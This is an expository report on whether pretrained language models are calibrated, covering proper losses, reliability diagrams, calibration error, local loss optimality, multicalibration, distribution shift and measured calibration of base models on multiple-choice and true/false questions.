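# Calibration of pretrained language models under distribution shift as a test of whether they estimate probabilities faithfully

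## Calibration, next-token prediction and the question of fidelity

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a predictor states and how often the predicted events happen. For example, events that a well-calibrated predictor calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. The idea developed in weather forecasting, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which assign a probability to every possible next piece of a text. These probabilities often match the observed frequencies well on familiar kinds of question, but the match often gets worse after further training or on unfamiliar material. It is less clear what this shows about the model. It may have been estimating probabilities all along and had less information to use in the new cases, or it may have relied on something that only correlated with those probabilities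 during training.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token in its vocabulary, and the numbers add up to 1. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use a sentence about somebody's lunch: after the word "tuna", a good predictor offers "sandwich" as a likely continuation, along with others such as "salad". Multiplying these numbers along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

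$$P(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i} P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

So the same model can score an existing text or write a new one. To write, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Training uses the scoring direction. The training program takes a passage from a large corpus, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and charges the model minus the logarithm of that probability. This charge is the log loss, also called cross-entropy loss. Over a whole text the charges add up, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) write it:

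$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big]$$

Using logarithms to base 2 gives the loss in bits. The loss is about 0.5 bits when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.7, 3.3 bits at 0.1 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. If the model gives the right token a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

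Suppose that "sandwich" follows a given context 70% of the time, and treat all other words as one outcome. A model that gives "sandwich" a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1.10 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.5, and no other probability gives a lower loss. A loss is *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the true probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) states this formally. If $\ell(p,q)$ is the expected loss of forecast $p$ when outcomes follow the distribution $q$, the loss is proper when $\ell(q,q) \le \ell(p,q)$ for every $p$, and strictly proper when equality holds only at $p=q$. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared distance between forecast and outcome. The absolute error $|y-p|$ is not proper, because a forecaster minimises its expected value on an event with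 a 70% chance by saying 100%. A real network may still not report the true probabilities, since minimising a proper loss over a restricted family of predictors can produce a badly calibrated one (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*).

A *base model* is a language model that has had only this training. Its corpus has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes. *Post-training* is everything developers do to a base model afterwards: supervised fine-tuning on instructions and good responses, optimisation towards the responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe it as a second stage that refines the base model, often to reduce confident falsehoods. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning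 favour whole responses that people or automatic graders rate highly, and neither directly rewards a match between a probability and a frequency in the corpus.

### Calibrated and still uninformative

For an event that either happens or does not, let $y$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the stated probability. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p] = p$$

for every value of $p$ that it states. In words: collect all the cases in which it said $p$, and the event must have happened in a share $p$ of them. The condition is about groups of cases. A single forecast of 70% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

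Calibration is also easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Kalai and Vempala call a predictor that always gives the annual average "trivially calibrated", and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, had already made the same point about always forecasting an event's long-run frequency.

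Now suppose the town has a second forecaster, who owns a barometer. On one day in four the pressure is low and the chance of rain is 90%. On all other days it is 10%, so the average is still 30%. She forecasts 90% or 10% accordingly, and she is calibrated too. Her brother reads the same barometer but exaggerates, forecasting 99% or 1%. He is miscalibrated, but for most purposes he is still a better guide than the man who says 30% every day. His average log loss is also lower, at 0.68 bits a day compared with 0.88 for the constant forecaster, while his sister's is 0.47.

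An exact identity explains these figures. Bröcker proved it for proper scores in general, and for log loss it follows from the decomposition that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, set out:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log S_Y] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(C \,\|\, S)] + H(Y \mid S)$$

Here $S$ is the stated distribution, $S_Y$ is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and $C$ is the actual distribution of outcomes across all cases where $S$ was stated. The calibration term, $\mathrm{KL}(C\|S) = \sum_k C_k \log (C_k/S_k)$, measures the mismatch between $C$ and $S$, and is zero only when they agree. $H(Y \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the prediction is known. The constant forecaster's 0.88 bits and the barometer reader's 0.47 are all remaining uncertainty. The exaggerator has 0.47 bits of remaining uncertainty plus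 0.21 for miscalibration. Its remaining uncertainty is the same as the barometer reader's because "99%" and "1%" separate the days just as well as "90%" and "10%".

Relabelling can correct only miscalibration. A listener who knows the exaggerator's habits can interpret "99%" as "90%", which removes the 0.21 bits. Relabelling doesn't help with a forecaster who always gives the same probability. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make this precise by further splitting the remaining uncertainty into information that was in the input but is missing from the prediction (0.41 bits for the constant forecaster) and uncertainty that the input could not have resolved (0.47 bits).

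The old trigram models, which predict each word from only the previous two, are the language-model version of the constant forecaster. As Kalai and Vempala note, they are naturally calibrated at the level of tokens, but the text they generate is mostly gibberish.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

When a question has several possible answers, researchers usually look only at the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, and call that probability its *confidence*. To check calibration they sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average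 absolute gap, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it. Here are invented figures for 1,000 questions:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 100 | 32% | 35% | 3 points |
| 40–60% | 200 | 51% | 48% | 3 points |
| 60–80% | 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 400 | 92% | 80% | 12 points |

The ECE is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 12 = 8.7$ points. The diagram also shows that this model is roughly calibrated when it is unsure but overconfident when it is sure. Neither measures informativeness, and the man who forecasts 30% every day would score an ECE of zero. The ECE also depends on the bins. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early large study at the AI company Anthropic, used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions,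 whereas the table above uses bins of equal width. Berta and colleagues warn that binned estimates are biased in any case.

Measuring a language model's calibration also requires choosing how to obtain its confidence. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so the experimenter can take the probability of the token "B" directly. For open questions, the probability of one answer may be spread over many strings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of the capital of France, to which a model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. They sample many replies, group those that mean the same and count the replies in each group. *Semantic calibration* is agreement between these counts and the truth. Another method is to ask the model to write down a percentage. These methods can give different confidences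 for the same model and question, so a calibration figure means little unless the method is reported with it.

Calling a model calibrated also means little without specifying the set of questions, because, as Nakkiran and colleagues stress, the definition depends on the distribution of cases over which one averages. If the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right 60% of the time in chemistry and 80% of the time in history, the model is perfectly calibrated at that level on an even mixture of the two, but overconfident in chemistry and underconfident in history.

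### Two ways for the inputs to change

A *distribution shift* is any difference between training and testing in the distribution of inputs or in how outcomes depend on inputs. The joint distribution of an input $x$ and an outcome $y$ factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and a shift can alter either factor. In a *covariate shift*, the input distribution changes from $p(x)$ to some $q(x)$, while the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ is usually called *concept shift*. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) presents both in this notation.

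*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a text example of covariate shift, in which a sentiment classifier trained on posts from one social platform is used on another. A given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both platforms, but people on the new platform write different posts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates a change in the relation between input and label with the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States. The likely next word after the same half-sentence about ordering a drink therefore depends on where the speaker lives.

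If a wet season brings low pressure on half the days and nothing else changes, it rains on 50% of days. The man who says 30% is now off by twenty points. The barometer reader is as calibrated as before, because her probabilities are still right for each kind of day and only the mix of days has changed. If instead the climate changes so that low pressure brings rain only 60% of the time, her 90% forecast is wrong too, even though she reads the barometer the same way.

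For language models, which of the two kinds of shift occurs depends on what the context contains. If the text mentions that the speaker is in Atlanta, region is part of the input, and moving to a new region changes only how often different inputs occur. When the text doesn't indicate the region, the same move changes the probabilities of the next word given the context. The same is true of dates and the writer's identity.

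### Calibrated to text or to the world

So far, this report has assumed that it is clear what it means for a prediction to come true. That is clear for weather forecasts, but for a language model "came true" has two possible meanings, and a prediction can come true in one sense but not the other.

Training on text sets one standard of calibration, which a model meets if the continuations it gives a probability of 30% follow 30% of the time in writing of that kind. A second standard compares the model's probabilities with what is true. Kadavath and colleagues grade their models' answers by "accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)", which is close to this second standard, though it still depends on human opinion. Kalai and colleagues remark that a corpus inevitably contains errors and half-truths. If six pages in ten give the wrong year for a battle, a model perfectly calibrated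 to those pages puts 60% on the wrong year, which is a confident mistake by the second standard.

The standards diverge even where the corpus contains no errors. Many facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no rule, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate the size of this gap from the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts do, one should expect a base model to produce false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The people who wrote the corpus knew the dates and stated them without hedging, and a model trained to imitate them does the same. The essay *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (behaviour cloning is training by imitation) expresses this as $P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)P(h)$, where $h$ is something the writer knows and the model does not. Sampling a text from the model then amounts to drawing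 some $h$ at random and writing as if one had observed it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Each answer looks certain on its own, and the uncertainty shows only when the answers are compared.

Stated percentages raise the same difficulty more sharply. In a forum discussion of forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4, one commenter observed that if people rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a model that imitated them perfectly would round as well. It would predict the text perfectly, writing "30%" exactly where people do, but its forecasts would contain the same rounding errors. In the middle of the scale, rounding mainly loses information, because events with chances between 25% and 35% may still average 30%. At the ends it also harms calibration, because an event with a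 4% chance is given "0%", and some events given that forecast will happen.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) notes that a model could also be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, without having the beliefs that made that person calibrated.

### Faithful predictors and proxies

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 449 papers on language processing and identified several motives for testing models on new inputs, one of which is to find out whether a model learned its task in the intended way. Studies with this motive treat failure on new inputs as proof that the model did not, and that its earlier success came from some superficial pattern. Applying the same reasoning to probabilities gives a specific hypothesis about language models, which requires two terms to state.

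A *faithful predictor* is a model whose output, even on unfamiliar inputs, is its best estimate of the probability of what comes next, given what it has learned. Its estimates can still be inaccurate, because what it has learned may be incomplete or wrong. A *proxy* is a quantity that tracked the right probability in training and that the model uses instead of estimating that probability. One possible proxy is how common a phrase is. Paris is both the capital of France and the city mentioned most often alongside it, so a model that scored cities by how often they appear with a country's name would do well when asked for France's capital, and on many similar questions. It would do worse on Australia, because Sydney is mentioned more often than Canberra. On familiar questions where more frequent answers are more likely to be true, this model's reliability diagram could look just like a faithful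 predictor's. If calibration then fails on new inputs, the failure raises the question of whether the model was using a proxy all along.

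## Why training on log loss produces calibration, and where the argument stops

The common explanation for the calibration of language models is that log loss is proper, so the predictor with the lowest possible loss reports the true probabilities, which are calibrated. This is correct, but no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. A network of a given size can compute only some functions, and the true distribution of human text is almost certainly not one of them. Training also finds only an approximate minimum among the functions the network can compute.

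Such limits can leave even the best available predictor badly calibrated, as Błasiok and colleagues show for logistic regression, one of the simplest models trained on log loss. In their example, half of the cases have outcome 0 and a measurement $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have outcome 1 and an $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore zero below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can't reproduce these steps because it fits a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest log loss gives about 79% at $x = 0.9$, where the true probability is 50%, and about 83% at $x = 1.1$, where the outcome is certain. Logistic regression can also produce a flat 50%, which is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher, so training moves away from it.

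### Local loss optimality

A better argument asks less of the model. Suppose a model answers many questions with 70% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Someone could improve it with a crude rule: wherever the confidence is 70%, lower it to 60% and scale up the other answers to fill the gap. When the top answer is right, the rule raises the loss, since the right answer now has a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7. When the top answer is wrong, the rule lowers the loss, since every other answer has gained by a factor of 0.4/0.3. With natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), the average saving per question is

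$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx -0.092 + 0.115 = 0.023 \text{ nats.}$$

The rule uses only the model's output, so it relabels probabilities just as a listener could relabel the exaggerating forecaster's. Błasiok and colleagues call this post-processing. They prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing of its probabilities lowers its expected loss. Among the cases where the predictor said $v$, the best number to state is the share in which the event happens, by the definition of a strictly proper loss. Replacing $v$ can therefore lower the loss exactly when that share differs from $v$.

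This condition is a form of *local loss optimality*, which means that none of a certain set of simple adjustments would lower the model's test loss (its average loss on new cases). A model can satisfy it and still be far from the truth, like the man who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning.

The exact version is still too strict for a neural network. It allows every possible relabelling, including ones that jump erratically between neighbouring probabilities, and one can't expect a network to have exploited all of those. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only smooth adjustments, whose size changes no faster than the prediction itself. The *post-processing gap* is the largest reduction in loss that such an adjustment can achieve. They pair it with a smooth measure of miscalibration,

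$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the stated probability, $y$ is the outcome, and $\eta$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. In words, it is the strongest correlation between the model's errors and any smooth function of its predictions.

The smoothness avoids a defect of the expected calibration error (ECE), which can jump when predictions change only slightly. If half the questions in a yes-or-no set have the answer yes, a model that gives every question a 50% chance of yes has a calibration error of zero. Changing its predictions to 51% where the answer is yes and 49% where it is no improves them, but without binning the ECE jumps to 0.49. This is because the answer is always yes where the model predicts 51% and always no where it predicts 49%. The smooth error rises only to about 0.005.

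For squared loss, the theorem is that

$$\mathrm{smCE}^2 \le \text{post-processing gap} \le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

For log loss, the adjustments act on the log-odds $\ln(v/(1-v))$, which a network computes just before converting its output into a probability. With the smooth error measured on that scale too, the bounds become $2\,\mathrm{smCE}^2$ and $4\,\mathrm{smCE}$. If the model above always states 70%, its smooth error is 0.1, so the possible saving is between 0.02 and 0.4 nats. The actual saving is 0.023 nats, close to the lower bound. The lower bound also implies that if no smooth adjustment could save more than 0.0001 nats per prediction, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.7 percentage points.

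This explains the failure of logistic regression. Bending its curve would lower the loss, but logistic regression can only produce curves whose log-odds follow a straight line. A deep network isn't restricted in this way, because a few extra layers can compute a smooth function of a single number. If a network has been trained until such additions no longer lower the loss, the theorem guarantees that it is nearly calibrated.

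Whether training gets that far is a separate question, and Błasiok and colleagues describe the connection to real networks as heuristic. They prove one version for an idealised procedure that minimises squared loss plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of complexity. If post-processing adds at most one unit of complexity, the model this procedure produces has a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Some theorists believe that ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters batch by batch, behaves as if it contained a similar penalty, but nobody has identified it. In practice, developers who could lower the test loss by adding a layer would probably have added it.

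Calibration on new cases also requires a low loss on new cases, and the training loss can be a poor guide to that. Many older image classifiers trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly. Their training loss kept falling while their loss on new images did not, and they were badly calibrated. Large language models usually pass through a huge corpus about once, so each batch is nearly new text and the two losses stay close. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often train past that point.

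### From single tokens to whole answers

The theorem so far covers one probability for one event, such as the letter that answers a multiple-choice question. It does not obviously extend to an answer written as a sentence, because training rewards the right next token and the loss does not measure the meaning of a reply. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of how calibration over meanings could arise anyway.

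A function $B$ groups replies by meaning. For a question about the capital of Australia, $B$ puts "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" in one class and "Sydney" in another. The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of the replies in its most likely class. $B$ can be chosen freely, so the same theory would also cover a function that grouped replies by language or length.

The next ingredient is a way to change the model's confidence in an answer without disturbing anything else. Nakkiran and colleagues use *exponential tilting*, which multiplies the probability of each reply $z$ by a factor $e^{w(z)}$ and then rescales everything so that the total is 1 again:

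$$\tilde p(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{w(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{w(z')}}$$

For the adjustments that matter here, $w(z)$ equals some number $\tau$ for every reply in the top class and zero for all others. The number $\tau$ may depend on the model's confidence but on nothing else about the question. To lower a confidence of 70% to 60%, $\tau$ must be about −0.44, which multiplies each reply in the top class by 0.643 before rescaling. With invented probabilities:

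| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 40% | 34.3% |
| "It's Canberra" | 20% | 17.1% |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 10% | 8.6% |
| "Sydney" | 20% | 26.7% |
| "It's Sydney" | 10% | 13.3% |

The three Canberra replies keep the same probabilities relative to each other, as do the two Sydney replies. The change makes the prediction worse on this question because Canberra is correct. It helps only on average across all the questions on which the model is 70% confident, if the model gets 60% of them right.

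The central theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated in its semantic confidence on a set of questions exactly when no tilt of this kind lowers its log loss on that set. The reason is visible in a short calculation. Take the questions on which the confidence is $v$, and let $a$ be the share that the model gets right. A tilt of $\tau$ changes the average loss on them by

$$\ln(1 - v + v e^{\tau}) - a\tau.$$

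At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $v - a$. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small tilt in one direction lowers the loss. If they agree, the slope is zero, and because the expression is convex in $\tau$, no tilt can lower the loss. With $v = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the expression reaches its minimum of −0.023 at $\tau \approx -0.44$, the same saving as before. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a nearly calibrated model is one that tilting can barely improve.

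The results so far are proved, but they only restate calibration in terms of loss. To explain why a trained model should be calibrated, we also have to argue that after training, tilting could no longer reduce the loss. This is difficult because a tilt applies to whole replies, while a language model writes one token at a time and would have to carry out the tilt by adjusting its next-token probabilities.

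The adjustment turns out to be simple. Each candidate token's probability must be multiplied by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the probability that the reply will end up in the top class if it continues with that token. In the example, treating words as tokens, a reply that begins with "Sydney" never ends up in the Canberra class, so $g = 0$ and the multiplier is 1. For "Canberra" $g$ is 1 and the multiplier is 0.643. For "It's" the reply may still go either way. Two thirds of the replies that begin like this name Canberra, so the multiplier is 0.762. After rescaling, the probability of starting with "It's" hardly moves, from 30% to 30.5%, and most of the adjustment on that path happens at the next word, where "Canberra" falls from 67% to 56%.

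To apply the tilt, the network therefore needs two things before it has written anything: its overall confidence in the top answer, which determines $\tau$, and the value of $g$ for each possible first word. Both are facts about its own future output, so it can have them without having the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these values are available, a small additional circuit can carry out the tilt. The proof shows that a network can represent this circuit, but leaves open whether training would find it.

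Two links in the explanation remain conjectures. The first is that a tilt that is easy to represent is also easy to learn. The second is that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn, which leaves the base model locally loss-optimal with respect to all of them. Nakkiran and colleagues find the second assumption plausible because it is weak. It allows the model to be far from the best possible predictor, as long as no improvement that is easy to learn remains. A related theorem about loss minimisation in large networks, discussed below, also concerns representation rather than learning.

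The conjecture makes predictions that could fail. A base model should be calibrated over meanings when it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. An experimenter can test whether it can do this by sampling the model's answers, then training a small add-on to the same model to produce the final answer immediately, with matching frequencies. The test doesn't use the correct answers, so it predicts calibration without measuring it. The condition should fail when a model reasons at length before answering a hard mathematical problem, because the result of the reasoning isn't available when the model produces its first word. The theory doesn't cover preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, since they don't minimise log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues' own experiments largely agree with these predictions.

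Even if the conjecture holds, it covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. For the entire distribution over answers to be calibrated, the model would have to be optimal against a much larger set of tilts, in which the adjustment to each answer may depend on the probabilities of all the others. Nakkiran and colleagues regard that set as too large to learn. A base model could therefore be accurate in its confidence about its first choice but assign misleading probabilities to its second and third.

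### Calibration within subgroups

In the earlier example, the model's 70% answers are right 60% of the time in chemistry and 80% of the time in history. On an even mixture of the two, replacing 70% with another single number can't lower the loss, but a rule that also depends on the subject can. Lowering the confidence to 60% in chemistry would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats per question, and raising it to 80% in history would reduce it by 0.026. If the network can distinguish chemistry from history, which is easy, the argument from local loss optimality applies to this rule too.

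*Multicalibration* is the corresponding property. It requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of a large collection of groups at once. Formally, one chooses a class of functions $c(x, f(x))$ with values between −1 and 1, known as auditors, and requires for every one of them that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\,c(x, f(x))\,(y - f(x))\,]\big| \le \gamma.$$

An auditor that equals 1 on chemistry questions and 0 elsewhere checks whether the average prediction in chemistry matches the average outcome. One that equals 1 only on chemistry questions with a prediction near 70% checks calibration at that level. A richer class of auditors imposes a stronger requirement. If the class contained an auditor for every possible group and $\gamma$ were zero, the predictor would have to state the true probability for almost every input.

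Multicalibration can therefore help reveal whether a model relies on a proxy. The model that picks capitals by how often a city is mentioned might be calibrated over all countries together if its overconfidence about countries like Australia offsets its underconfidence about countries like France. An auditor who could recognise countries like Australia would detect the overconfidence, and a network that could recognise them could lower its loss by treating them differently. Training on log loss thus discourages reliance on a proxy to the extent that the network can detect where the proxy fails.

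*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for networks with $n$ nodes whose squared loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable at that size. For any $\alpha > 0$, every such network is multicalibrated to within $\gamma = \sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$ against auditors that are networks with $k$ nodes, except at no more than $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$. This holds even if networks of that size cannot approximate the true probabilities. The result extends to other proper losses, including log loss.

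The proof has the same structure as the argument about relabelling. If an auditor finds a correlation of size $\beta$ with the model's errors, then adding $\beta$ times the auditor's output to the prediction lowers the squared loss by at least $\beta^2$. The corrected predictor is also a neural network, with $k + 2$ more nodes. So if a network of size $n$ has a large violation, either it was not close to the best of its size, or the best achievable loss drops sharply between $n$ and $n + k + 2$ nodes. The best achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and cannot rise as networks grow, so it can drop sharply at only a limited number of sizes, which are the unlucky ones.

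The guarantee is weaker for rarer groups. The bound $\gamma$ applies to the error averaged over all inputs, so within a group that makes up a share $p$ of them, the average error may be as large as $\gamma/p$. Suppose the auditors have 1,000 nodes, the loss is exactly the lowest for its size, and the average prediction in each recognisable group must be within ten percentage points of the average outcome. For groups that make up at least 10% of inputs, $\gamma$ must be 0.01, and at most about ten million network sizes are unlucky. For groups of 1%, the limit rises to about a billion. For groups of one in a million, it is about $10^{17}$, which is more nodes than any existing network has, so the theorem guarantees nothing about real models for groups this rare. These are upper limits, and real networks may do much better. But for a simpler family of functions and a slightly weaker property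 than multicalibration, Błasiok and colleagues construct cases where the number of unlucky sizes grows in proportion to $k/\alpha$.

Their theorem also assumes unlimited data and computing power, and it doesn't cover any particular training algorithm. They call the setting "highly unrealistic" and warn against taking the result as a promise that ordinary training will produce fairness. They knew of no experiments that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. Still, the theorem is the closest proved result to the assumption that pretraining exhausts the easy improvements.

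### The guarantee belongs to a distribution

Each of these theorems concerns loss and calibration on the same distribution of cases. If no tilt can reduce a model's loss on a given mixture of questions, the model is calibrated on that mixture. This does not imply that it is calibrated on a different mixture, let alone on questions where the relation between input and outcome has changed.

Even in ordinary calibration tests, researchers take a base model trained on a broad corpus and test it on a set of trivia questions or school mathematics problems. Strictly, the theorem applies only if the model is locally loss-optimal on each test set separately. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it is, and consider this plausible when the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the training corpus.

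Multicalibration offers a cleaner justification. Suppose two test sets are distinct parts of the training distribution, and tilts may now also depend on which part a question comes from. A model is then calibrated on both parts exactly when no tilt improves it on the whole distribution. The network needs to predict its own answers and recognise the kind of question. Trivia and arithmetic are easy to tell apart, so this adds little difficulty. It would add much more for questions that look ordinary but differ from similar ones in some hidden way.

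Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to violate the assumption. Its questions are about common misconceptions, where the answer that people often write is false. They treat the dataset as outside the distribution that the theory covers, so miscalibration there would not contradict the theory. This is reasonable, because a model calibrated to text should put much of its probability on the misconception. But the theory rules out little on its own. If the only evidence that a test set is unfamiliar is that the model is miscalibrated on it, no result could count against the theory. Testing it requires a separate measure of familiarity, such as how often similar questions appear in the corpus.

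### Rare inputs

Being in the training distribution is not enough either, if an input is rare there. Suppose the questions on which the model is 70% confident and 60% right account for one in a million of its training predictions. Correcting them would still save 0.023 nats each, but the average training loss would fall by only

$$10^{-6} \times 0.023 \approx 2 \times 10^{-8} \text{ nats.}$$

Training ends long before a developer could notice an improvement of that size. Even a much worse error adds little to the average loss when it is this rare. If the model gave 99.9% to a wrong answer on every one of these questions, moving that probability to the other answers would reduce the loss by about 6.9 nats per question, but the average loss by only $7 \times 10^{-6}$ nats. A model could therefore be confidently wrong throughout this group and still have an average loss within 0.0001 nats of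 the best that any adjustment could achieve, which keeps its overall smooth calibration error below one percentage point.

By the same calculation, if training could lower the loss by only another 0.0001 nats, a group making up 0.4% of predictions could still have 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, but a group making up 5% could not, because correcting it would lower the loss by more than ten times that amount. A low loss is therefore good evidence of calibration on the large, recognisable categories of text that make up most of a corpus.

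Models can still be calibrated on rare inputs. The calculation concerns a correction that helps with only one rare kind of question, but a network uses the same parameters for everything it reads. If many rare kinds of question together make up 10% of predictions and the model is overconfident on all of them in the same way, a single correction would reduce the average loss by 0.0023 nats, a hundred thousand times more than for one kind alone. Training could well find this correction, provided that the network can detect something these questions have in common. A general method of estimating how likely an answer is to be right would correct the overconfidence, and it would also work on questions that the model has never seen. But a shortcut that fails only on a few scattered kinds of question would add almost nothing to the training loss, so a low loss gives little reason to think that training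 has removed it.

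## How well calibrated base models are on familiar questions

The theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated on the large, recognisable kinds of text in its corpus, which plausibly include quiz questions. Most later work starts from a measurement by Kadavath and colleagues. They tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. Their questions came mainly from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of test tasks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

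### Choosing a letter

Each prompt gave a question, listed the possible answers as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". The experimenters read off the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a question set that is difficult for language models. Calibration error fell in almost all cases as the models grew. It also fell when the prompt contained five solved examples.

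The reliability diagrams make the models look somewhat better calibrated than the error figures do, because the diagrams pool the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, three of the four probabilities that go into the diagram are easy to calibrate. Kadavath and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) from only the most likely option, and they note that this makes the error larger.

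The model had to see the options because otherwise the probability of an answer is divided among its wordings. Comparing the probability of "George Washington, the first US president" with that of "Barack Obama" would partly measure how people usually phrase the answer. The letters matter too, since calibration was poorer in BIG-Bench's default format, where the prompt lists the options without letters and the model has to write out its choice in full.

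This format also makes the task easier, since the model only has to compare a few concrete options. Calibration got much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of them.

The solved examples probably help because a base model continues documents. In a corpus, a lone question might be followed by a correct answer, a wrong one or another question. Kadavath and colleagues drew their examples at random from the same test, so the prompt looked like a quiz with an answer key. The low errors therefore apply to a model given a prompt that shows what kind of text to expect.

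Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran the lettered test on MMLU with six newer base models, using a prompt without solved examples. They also tried other ways of obtaining a confidence from the same models. The last three columns give the ECE in percentage points:

| Base model | Accuracy | Probability of the letter | Probability of "true" | Written percentage |
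|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 63% | 6.6 | 19.1 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74% | 5.7 | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 68% | 4.3 | 16.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81% | 4.0 | 13.3 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49% | 6.2 | 2.1 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73% | 10.3 | 4.3 | 52.1 |

With letters, the errors lie between 4 and 10 points, so the 2022 result broadly holds for newer models. The trend with size is much less clear. The larger model is slightly better calibrated in the Llama and Qwen families and clearly worse in the Gemma family. (The paper describes this error as an average over all four options, but some of its values for fine-tuned models are too large for such an average, so the letter column probably describes the top answer only.)

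### Judging whether an answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models could judge an answer on its own, which choosing the best of four options doesn't require. They turned each multiple-choice question into two true/false questions, one proposing the correct answer and the other a randomly chosen wrong option. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated here too, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

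The model did worse when it judged answers it had generated itself. Without examples in the prompt, the probability it gave to "true" usually stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonable. A model's own wrong answers are hard for it to judge because it can only generate answers to which it already gives some probability. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at separating right from wrong answers when a smaller model had written them.

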